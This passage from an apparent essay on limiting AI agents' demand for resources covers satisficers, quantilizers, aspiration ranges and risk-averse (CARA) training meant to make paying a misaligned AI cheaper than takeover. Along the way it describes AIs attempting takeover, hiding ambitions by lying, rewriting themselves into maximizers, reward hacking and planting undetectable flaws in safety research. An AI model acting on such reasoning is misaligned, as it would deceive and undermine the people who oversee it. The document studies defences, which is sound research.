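Designers could also subtract points for the resources the agent uses. The machine with the red car can gain at most 0.01 points by removing all its doubt, so it will never accept a larger total penalty. A penalty of a millionth of a point per unit therefore limits it to 10,000 units, however heavy the tail. It is difficult, though, to make the penalty cover every resource. If it covers electricity but not labor, the machine can persuade people to check the car for it.

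Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find resources much less costly to acquire than humans do. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the AI's desires. That is a good reply to predictions about an AI whose goals are unknown. But better technology reduces the energy and time needed for a given result, which makes the result less costly to an agent that minds using them.

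Taking resources can also make failure more likely. A commenter on an older post about limited agents suggested that an AI with a modest goal might not try to take over the world, because people would oppose it and it might lose. Suppose the machine could seize enough resources to remove all its doubt, but with a 0.1 percent chance that people would stop it and scrap the car. If its checks catch nine mistakes in ten, four of them leave a doubt of one in a million, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. If its checks are probably almost useless, 510 of them still leave a doubt of about 0.5 percent, so the attempt is worthwhile.

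This reply depends on people being able to resist and on the AI being safe if it leaves them alone. But *If Anyone Builds It* warns that even an AI with satiable goals might see people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence.

### Agents that settle for enough

All these replies leave the agent maximizing. Another approach is to build an agent that stops once it has done well enough. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that living things usually behave this way, and called it "satisficing". *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski 2016) describes satisficers as agents that reach good enough goals instead of optimal ones. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard rule as searching until some action has a value above an "aspiration level", then continuing to choose that action.

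A threshold limits a satisficer's demand for resources only if the satisficer can reach it with modest resources. A satisficer that wanted to be 99 percent sure the car was red would never check it, because it would be that sure from the start. To be 99.9 percent sure, it would need one check if checks catch nine mistakes in ten, and nine if they are equally likely to catch any fraction of mistakes. If checks are probably almost useless, it would need about six billion, far more than any maximizer in the table.

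Armstrong (2011) raises a different problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer aims for an expected nine paperclips, so it meets its target once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. Instead of working out a complicated plan for making them, a satisficer that can rewrite its own code could turn itself into a maximizer, which would then do the planning. A maximizer gets at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same utility function, so the rewrite is an acceptable way to reach the target, and possibly the easiest. Commenters added that a satisficer without access to its own code could build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its target.

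One of them, BruceyB, constructed a case where a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally is a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss Sally expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine to get ten, so it would expect nine before the toss.

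Sally needs to rewrite herself because she judges each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole plan, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips. Armstrong concluded that satisficers of this kind already behave like maximizers in many situations. But someone pointed out in reply that when several plans meet the target, such an agent can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule.

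That rule matters because a satisficer has no preference between a harmless plan and a disastrous one if both are good enough. Armstrong's argument shows that the agent has no built-in reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, but not that it wants to become one. He is right that designers would have to deliberately forbid the agent from making maximizers, and such a rule is hard to write.

Commenters disagreed partly because they used "satisficer" in two ways. An agent that wants an *expected* nine paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, since the average is ten. An agent whose *score* stops rising at nine paperclips would reject that gamble and make nine. But this second agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It can always raise its expected score by becoming more certain that it has nine, so it keeps checking.

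Requiring the agent to stay above its target doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong noted that the agent might blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expected score can't fall if it never receives new information.

Some people also recommend satisficing for social reasons. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI should help meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. It defines satisficing as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without taking any single objective to an extreme. A commenter had suggested to Armstrong that an agent with several targets might be safer, because maximizing one thing could put the others out of reach. He answered that several targets can be combined into one by looking only at the target with the smallest margin. An agent with many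 thresholds still has no reason to prefer an ordinary way of meeting them, but it has fewer ways to do harm if the thresholds cover most of what people care about.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to supply that reason in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It then does the following.

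1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, such as 10 percent.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

The last step makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If γ(a) is the original probability of an action, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) is any harm it does that the utility function leaves out, then

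Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the agent chose at random from the actions people take. This limit holds even if designers don't know what the harm is, as long as it is never negative.

Here is how this might work for the red car. The figures are invented.

| What a person might do | Probability | Chance the car ends up red |
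|---|---|---|
| Paint it quickly by hand | 50% | 90% |
| Hire a professional | 40% | 99% |
| Hire a professional and an inspector | 9.9999% | 99.9% |
| Seize the town and put the car under guard | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

A maximizer would seize the town. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the last two rows. It seizes the town with a probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times the human rate, and otherwise hires the professional and the inspector. It succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 94.6 percent for people. Lowering q to 0.01 would raise the probability of seizing the town to 1 in 10,000 and barely improve the chance of a red car, so a smaller q isn't always worth the extra risk.

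MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer proposal, argues that quantilizers avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer's demand for resources also has a limit, since it never takes more than the trusted distribution allows. Suppose the amounts people use follow a power law with a tail index of 2, and the quantilizer always ranks larger amounts higher. With q = 0.01, it uses ten times as much as people do on average. The multiple is 5.6 if the amounts follow an exponential distribution, and about 66 if they follow a power law with a tail index of 1.1, which is closer to the maximum of 100. These calculations assume that the trusted distribution describes what people actually do, so if it includes people who conquer countries,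 the quantilizer can also conquer countries.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and people take each step independently one time in ten, so they complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one step at a time and always ranks the harmful step highest, it completes the plan every time. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the probability to one in a billion, but the agent would have to evaluate entire plans in advance. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

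In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when the guarantee holds. He divides what designers want into the reward they wrote down and an unwritten part, and assumes that human demonstrations, on average, don't do too badly on the unwritten part. If that part has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying people has any guarantee, because the enormous benefits of some human actions might cancel the enormous harms of others, and a quantilizer could happen to select the harmful ones.

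Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this reward fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers in all three environments, but not always agents that simply imitated the demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game had a theoretical guarantee. The learned agents only approximated ideal quantilizers, so these results don't contradict the theory, but they suggest that the approximation matters.

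Language models often use a similar method called best-of-N, which generates N answers and picks the one with the highest score. It makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so its harm has the same kind of limit as a quantilizer's with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the method is vulnerable when the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual ones. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that control robots, where selection increasingly favors actions with overestimated scores as N grows. With N = 75, choosing at random with a preference for higher scores helped only modestly, and no single strength of preference was best for both safety and task completion across every type of scoring error.

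### Aiming for a range

A goal with an upper limit can give an agent a reason not to become a maximizer. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Handing control to a paperclip maximizer would push the expected number above this range.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops this idea into a general design. The user chooses several quantities to measure and an "aspiration set", the range of acceptable expected totals. In the paper's example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities into one score, so it has nothing to maximize.

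The agent first works out which expected totals it can achieve. At each step, it picks an action it prefers for other reasons. If necessary, it chooses randomly between that action and others that bring the expected total back toward the range. Suppose its target is an expected total of 10 paperclips, but its preferred action leads to an expected total of at least 12 and another action to at most 6. It can choose the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 6 = 10. After each step, it sets a new range for the remaining steps so that the original range still holds overall. Dima and colleagues prove that this works whenever the original range is achievable.

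The same method can set ranges for probabilities. The machine with the car could aim for at least a 99 percent chance that the car is red and at most a one-in-a-million chance of spending more than $10,000. Once it met both conditions, it would have no reason to keep checking. If its checks weren't good enough to meet them, it would learn this from the calculation before spending anything.

As with satisficing, many plans may be acceptable, including some that are harmful. Dima and colleagues therefore add safety criteria for choosing among them. For example, the agent can avoid situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable, or stay close to how people usually do the task. They advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. They recommend that the agent choose partly at random, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to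 be harmful in some special way.

The guarantee covers only averages, so the agent in the paperclip example might make 12 or 6 paperclips and never 10, although it could prefer actions with results that vary less. The proof also assumes a finite world that the agent can model exactly and in which no situation recurs. Preliminary experiments suggest that agents could learn to aim for a range of values for a single quantity without such a model. The limits apply only to what the user thought to measure, so a machine with a limit on money but not on electricity could still use a whole city's supply to keep its car red.

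## Agents built to be satisfied with little

Target ranges limit only the quantities that a user thought to measure. Another approach is to train an agent so that, whatever it wants, every kind of resource, including money and computing power, quickly loses value for it as it gets more. A small payment would then give it nearly everything it could gain. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed this in June 2026, in the Forethought paper that supplied the earlier example of an AI that stays loyal for about 10 cents a day. They assume that developers may fail to give an AI the goal they intended, so that it ends up wanting paperclips, for instance. With this training, developers could still pay it to cooperate.

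They recommend CARA, the utility function 1 − e^(−αw) from the earlier example, where α was 0.01 per dollar. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) work out how an agent with this function would treat small bets. It would take a sure $39 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but it would choose the bet over a sure $37. It would still accept good bets, such as a 75 percent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

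### The price of cooperation

In the earlier example, the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over if it rebels and a 51 percent chance of being paid x dollars if it cooperates. Otherwise it gets nothing. The universe is worth almost exactly 1 to this AI, so it cooperates when

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to be above 100 · ln 51, or about $393, which explains the earlier figure of $394. If p is the chance of payment and q is the chance of a successful takeover, the general formula is

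x = (1/α) · ln(p / (p − q)).

The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula because this AI barely distinguishes between a few thousand dollars and the universe. The two probabilities matter much more. If the AI were 90 percent sure of payment instead of 51 percent, the price would fall from $393 to $81. If it were still 51 percent sure of payment but takeover had only a 1 percent chance of success, $2 would be enough. If the AI thinks a successful takeover is at least as likely as payment, no sum is enough.

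A larger α would make the AI cheaper still, but Forethought warns that an overly cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394. Developers have more room to lower α. With α at 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and its price rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a day of superintelligent labor would be worth much more than that. The total cost also depends on whether copies of an AI care about one another's income. If they don't, paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day.

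Outsiders would find it hard to bribe such an AI. If it thinks it has a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 from its developers and at most a 50 percent chance of receiving anything from a rival, the rival can't sway it by offering more, even if it offers the universe. The AI would also avoid risky investments, which would make it hard to turn its wages into a fortune.

The AI still prefers more resources to fewer. Forethought accepts that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer, but doubts that developers could train one, partly because many training tasks require AIs to acquire resources. Forethought therefore proposes keeping the preference for more resources and trying to remove the stronger kinds of demand.

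### Whether the AI would keep these preferences

Preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe looks foolish, and a capable AI might reason its way out of it. Forethought replies that CARA has none of the usual defects that would push a reflective agent to change its preferences. A CARA agent maximizes expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The agent can also answer the argument that risks average out over many repetitions.

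A CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Many people who refuse one such bet would accept a hundred, because the average gain would be $5,000 and the chance of an overall loss about 1 in 2,300. The agent still refuses. When bets are independent, the average of e^(−αX) for the whole series is the product of the averages for each bet, and the agent refuses whenever the result is above 1. The average for each bet here is about 1.43, so every added bet makes the series less attractive. The same reasoning applies to a hundred copies of the AI that each face one bet.

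This shows that CARA is consistent, but not that an AI would keep it. The argument also assumes that the AI is certain of its utility function. An AI that gave some credence to a different account of its goal would start to behave differently without making a mistake.

### When the agent is unsure how much is enough

Suppose an agent knows that its goal levels off but doesn't know how quickly. It might give α a gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape k and rate β. The mean of α is then k/β. Averaging the utility function over the possible values of α gives

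1 − (1 + w/β)^(−k).

The exponential has become a power law, and relative risk aversion η approaches k + 1 as the agent gets richer. After a large payment, most of what the agent could still gain comes from the possibility that α is tiny, in which case its goal requires far more than it has. The same thing happened to the machine with the red car when it didn't know how good its checks were.

Caballé and Pomansky (1996) showed in *Mixed Risk Aversion* that a broad class of utility functions, including those most common in financial economics, are mixtures of exponential utility functions. Uncertainty about the satiation level can therefore make an agent's demand for resources fall slowly, even if developers trained it toward constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

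The price of cooperation becomes

x = β · [(p / (p − q))^(1/k) − 1].

The table applies this formula with a 50 percent chance of takeover. The mean of α is 0.01 in every row, so only the agent's uncertainty changes. All figures in this part and the next are calculations, not published results.

| What the agent believes about α | Price if payment is 51% likely | Price if payment is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
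| Exactly 0.01 | $393 | $81 |
| Gamma, k = 10 | $482 | $84 |
| Gamma, k = 1 | $5,000 | $125 |
| Gamma, k = 0.5 | $130,000 | $203 |
| Gamma, k = 0.1 | $10^18 | $33,000 |

At k = 1, the agent gives only a 1 percent chance to α being below 0.0001, yet it needs a payment almost 13 times as large as it would if it were certain of α. At k = 0.5, that chance is 8 percent and the payment is 330 times as large. But the utility function still has a ceiling, so some finite payment is always enough if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Most of the effect also disappears when the agent is more confident that it will be paid. If it is 90 percent sure, it needs to reach only 56 percent of its maximum utility when paid, and it can do that while still in doubt about the last few percent.

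Uncertainty about α also removes one of CARA's main attractions, that an agent doesn't become bolder as it grows richer. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in savings that it would keep even after a failed rebellion. If it is certain that α is 0.01, its price is still $393. If it is uncertain, with k = 1, its price rises from $5,000 to $55,000, because the savings already satisfy it under the values of α for which a little money is enough. If a failed rebellion would cost it the savings, however, the agent would cooperate without any new payment. Developers would do better to pay an uncertain agent in a form that it loses by rebelling.

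These results assume that complete satisfaction has a utility of 1 for every value of α. If the first dollar has the same value for every α instead, goals that are harder to satisfy have a higher maximum utility and contribute more to expected utility. At k = 2 and a 51 percent chance of payment, the price then rises from about $1,200 to $10,000. At k = 1, expected utility becomes logarithmic and unbounded, so a large enough prize would lead the agent to rebel whatever the fixed payment.

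Developers may be unsure about α even if the agent isn't. Their uncertainty doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it means they don't know how much to offer. If they think α follows the distribution with k = 1, an offer of $5,000 has about a 92 percent chance of being enough at 51 percent trust. To be 99 percent sure, they would have to offer about $39,000.

Doubt about which goal is right has a similar effect to doubt about how much a goal needs. An agent with a thousand equally likely CARA goals that compete for the same money must divide any payment among them, so its price is a thousand times that of an agent with one such goal, or about $393,000. If credences follow a power law with exponent s and each interpretation takes one unit to satisfy, the price at 51 percent trust is 31 units for s = 2 and about 7 × 10^16 units for s = 1.1. At 90 percent trust, the prices are one unit and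 about 1,900 units.

### When part of the agent is never satisfied

A goal with no satiation level at all is a harder test. Suppose an agent gives most of its weight to a CARA goal and the rest to a goal that is linear in resources. The linear goal scores 1 when the agent controls everything and proportionally less when it controls less. If its weight is m, a modest payment can bring the agent's utility close to 1 − m but no higher. Such a payment is enough only if

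m < 1 − q/p.

With the original probabilities, this threshold is just under 2 percent. The table gives the price above and below it, again assuming a 50 percent chance of takeover.

| Weight on the linear goal | Price if payment is 51% likely | Price if payment is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $393 | $81 |
| 1% | $464 | $82 |
| 1.9% | $739 | $84 |
| 5% | 61% of all resources | $88 |
| 10% | 80% of all resources | $96 |
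| 50% | 96% of all resources | 11% of all resources |
| 100% | 98% of all resources | 56% of all resources |

An agent that puts 1 percent weight on the linear goal is insatiable by the standard of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. It would still give up a 50 percent chance at the universe for a 51 percent chance of $464, because it values the $464 more than the rest of the universe.

As the weight rises, the price stays within a few hundred dollars almost up to the threshold, then jumps to a substantial fraction of everything. At 90 percent trust, the threshold is about 44 percent. Developers can move it by making payment more credible or takeover less likely to succeed.

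They would find it very hard to tell which side of it an AI is on. If controlling everything is worth $10^30, a linear goal with a weight of 5 percent changes the utility of a $100,000 prize by less than one part in 10^26. No test with affordable prizes could distinguish that agent from one with no linear goal. Hypothetical questions can involve higher stakes, but an AI that wants to hide its ambitions can lie.

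### Paying for wants the AI already has

Developers might not need to train new preferences if an AI already has some that are easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026) compares these preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies let people feed themselves honestly. An AI might similarly want a high score from the program that grades its work. If developers make cheating the only way to get that score, they give an otherwise helpful AI a reason to undermine them.

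Mallen suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers choose a task like those the AI will do in practice, and a neutral outcome for when they catch it misbehaving, such as an average score. They then offer the AI a choice between two options:

- a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a bonus for good work;
- a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.

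They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, and repeat this for different kinds of task. From then on, they give it S whenever they haven't caught it undermining their control. This payment gives the AI 99 percent of what it could gain from any inexpensive reward. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, S would be about $461.

If all the AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is more than 0.99 times the chance that developers will keep satisfying them. An AI that is 90 percent sure they will would need a chance of success above about 89 percent.

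The experiment works best when the AI's wants are separate for each task. For example, it can't measure a wish to have the AI's weights (the numbers that define the model) stored permanently, because developers can't honestly grant and deny that in successive trials. Some wants also inherently take a lot to satisfy, such as wanting to influence the model the company relies on for its most important research, or wanting high scores only because they lead to long-term power.

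Mallen's method does not protect against ambitious misaligned goals, and rewarding an AI that has them could make matters worse. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones would drive most of its behavior, although it would still be very reluctant to risk its reward.

The previous table helps separate these two effects. At 90 percent trust, an agent with a weight of 10 percent on a linear goal would accept $96 to give up an even chance of taking over. But the linear goal determines choices that can't affect its payment, such as whether to leave an undetectable flaw in its safety research. Redwood Research would therefore want evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy. It considers this evidence harder to get than a list of those wants.

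Satisfying an AI could also make it lazy. Developers could train it to work hard despite the rewards, but it might then get used to them and no longer find them enough. If the AI had been cutting corners because it wanted a high score, satisfying that desire might instead let it concentrate on being useful, especially in research that people can't check well.

Mallen tried the method in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, explaining the purpose and offering to donate money to charity or give the model something else it wanted. The model reluctantly chose a donation in one conversation and refused both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. That may be true, but it may also have judged that such preferences were unwelcome, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the method works.

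### How language models treat risk

Forethought's proposal requires an AI far more cautious about large sums than today's models are by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium of six models, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. The other four, all leading models, became more cautious as the stakes rose to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10 to 24 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash's and Claude Opus 5's from about 5 to 15 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from zero to about 8 percent.

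The direction of these premiums is encouraging, but they are tiny compared with those of a CARA agent. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of any huge prize at $69, so its premium on an even chance of $20 million would be more than 99.999 percent.

The caution may come from human patterns in the training data or from safety training. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) provides some support for the second explanation. It studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent.

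Deliberate training can go much further. In an experiment that Forethought cites, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on just 32 examples in a single pass. The model then chose cautiously between gambles and described itself as risk-averse without seeing the examples again. This supports the idea that models learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps quickly enough for developers to instill it before an AI can deceive them. The experiment doesn't show whether the risk aversion would persist when the stakes are much larger.

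In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned from small stakes carries over to much larger ones. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test imitated the choice between a likely, modest payment and a less likely but enormous gain. The prompts explained that the largest dollar figures stood for equally vast amounts of real resources, because the models otherwise responded that such sums made no sense.

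| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of CARA choices | about 70% |
| Worked examples, some with options that tie for best | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An AI that declines to rebel 70 percent of the time would decline ten independent opportunities in a row only about 3 percent of the time. They had more success with a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. It scored properly risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 percent of comparisons, so getting a model to choose the right answer seems harder than getting one to recognize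 it.

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a character to the model instead of showing it gambles. They wrote short first-person constitutions that included the CARA formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of each model was given the constitution and served as the teacher. A second copy was trained to give similar answers without the constitution, using 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations used the test's format of a menu with exact probabilities.

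Dhoot and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families and compared them with models trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues. On the standard test, the two approaches performed comparably. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by describing probabilities in words or having the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the other methods. On Gemma, the other methods did as well or better.

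The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favorable bet in a test of gambles that a CARA agent would be nearly indifferent to. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, an unintended effect. Describing the model as a certain kind of agent worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made it less cautious. The results suggest that models can learn risk aversion as a general trait, though how well they do so varies greatly between models.

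These experiments record what models choose in imagined situations with imaginary money, so they are weak evidence about an AI with a real opportunity to take over. Noise in a model's choices is another problem. According to *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a standard economic model of noisy choice predicts that, if people have CARA utility, those who choose most safely at small stakes will be the least likely to choose safely at larger ones. People don't always behave this way, so the economic model may be wrong about them.

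But the reason for the prediction matters for AIs too. Near the ceiling of a CARA utility function, very different outcomes have almost the same utility, so a little noise can change which one the agent chooses. In Forethought's example, the expected utility of cooperating for $394 exceeds that of rebelling by less than a ten-thousandth of the AI's utility scale. Even an infinite payment would widen the gap to only a hundredth of the scale, because the AI still thinks there is a 49 percent chance of receiving nothing.

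Suppose the AI's choices follow the logit formula, a common model of noisy choice, with a noise level of 0.1 on the same scale. It would then rebel at least 47 percent of the time, however large the payment. If it were instead 90 percent sure of receiving $1,000, it would rebel about 2 percent of the time. Forethought recommends paying hundreds or thousands of times the minimum to leave a margin for error. The larger payment protects against a mistaken estimate of α, but protecting against noisy choices requires greater trust or a smaller chance of takeover.

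### Objections and replies

Commenters on Forethought's proposal mainly doubted that training would carry over to a badly misaligned AI, which might pretend to be risk-averse until it had a chance to take over. Thornley agreed that nobody can be confident of any safety property then, but argued that risk aversion has advantages over other training targets. It can work with many goals, because even an AI that wants paperclips is safe to deal with if it values resources in the right way. Developers can also calculate which gamble a CARA agent should choose, whereas they often can't tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions.

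One training method Forethought suggests is to pay an AI real money throughout its ordinary training. The developers would set each payment so that the resulting rise in the AI's CARA utility was proportional to the reward it had just earned. Any strategy that earned more reward on average would then also give the AI higher expected utility, so it would learn its tasks and its attitude to money together. This works only if tasks have more than two possible results, because when a task can only succeed or fail, every agent prefers the higher chance of success, whatever its attitude to money.

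On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter objected that nobody knows how to choose a superintelligent AI's preferences, and that anyone who learned how could give it good ones. Thornley replied that the chance of success is high enough to justify trying, and probably higher for AIs that aren't yet superintelligent. He regards risk aversion as a failsafe to train alongside good goals, in case training fails to instill those goals.

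Some commenters thought a bolder AI could be better for people. It might attempt a takeover early, fail, and provide convincing evidence of danger, while a cautious one might accept payments or do nothing until it was strong enough to win. Thornley answered that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, probably above 1 percent, which is a large risk to take for evidence. A developer could instead look for evidence by giving a risk-averse AI $1,000 to spend freely and seeing what it buys. One commenter still expected a failed takeover to persuade more people, and worried that a very cautious AI would never accept such an offer.

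The proposal fails for an AI that is almost certain to succeed if it rebels. With α = 0.01, a guaranteed $800 gives an AI 99.97 percent of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 percent. If the AI doubts the guarantee, this threshold falls in proportion to its trust, to about 51 percent in Forethought's example. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might exceed any threshold, and hopes that weaker AIs would already have been paid to do enough safety research to make the later ones trustworthy.

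Deals with AIs depend most on trust, which developers may find hard to earn. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it has reason to suspect that any offer is a test. Many people will also make AIs offers that they don't intend to keep. Forethought's main answer is that developers should actually pay AIs, starting in training, and make commitments that are hard to fake, such as a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfill AIs' reasonable requests. Small payments help build trust because developers can make many of them and an AI can see that developers have little reason to cheat. That advantage disappears if uncertainty about its goals leads an AI to demand a large part of the world's resources.

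CARA also limits how much utility an agent can gain, but not how much it can lose. Forethought gives the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. To avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones. An AI with similar preferences about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a small chance of something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within firm constraints.

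That warning applies to the machine told to do what is good, and uncertainty about α makes the problem worse. A loss of L multiplies disutility by e^(αL), and the average of this factor over a gamma distribution for α is infinite once L reaches β. With k = 1 and a mean α of 0.01, β is $100. The agent would refuse any plan with the slightest chance of leaving it more than $100 in debt, however much good the plan might do.
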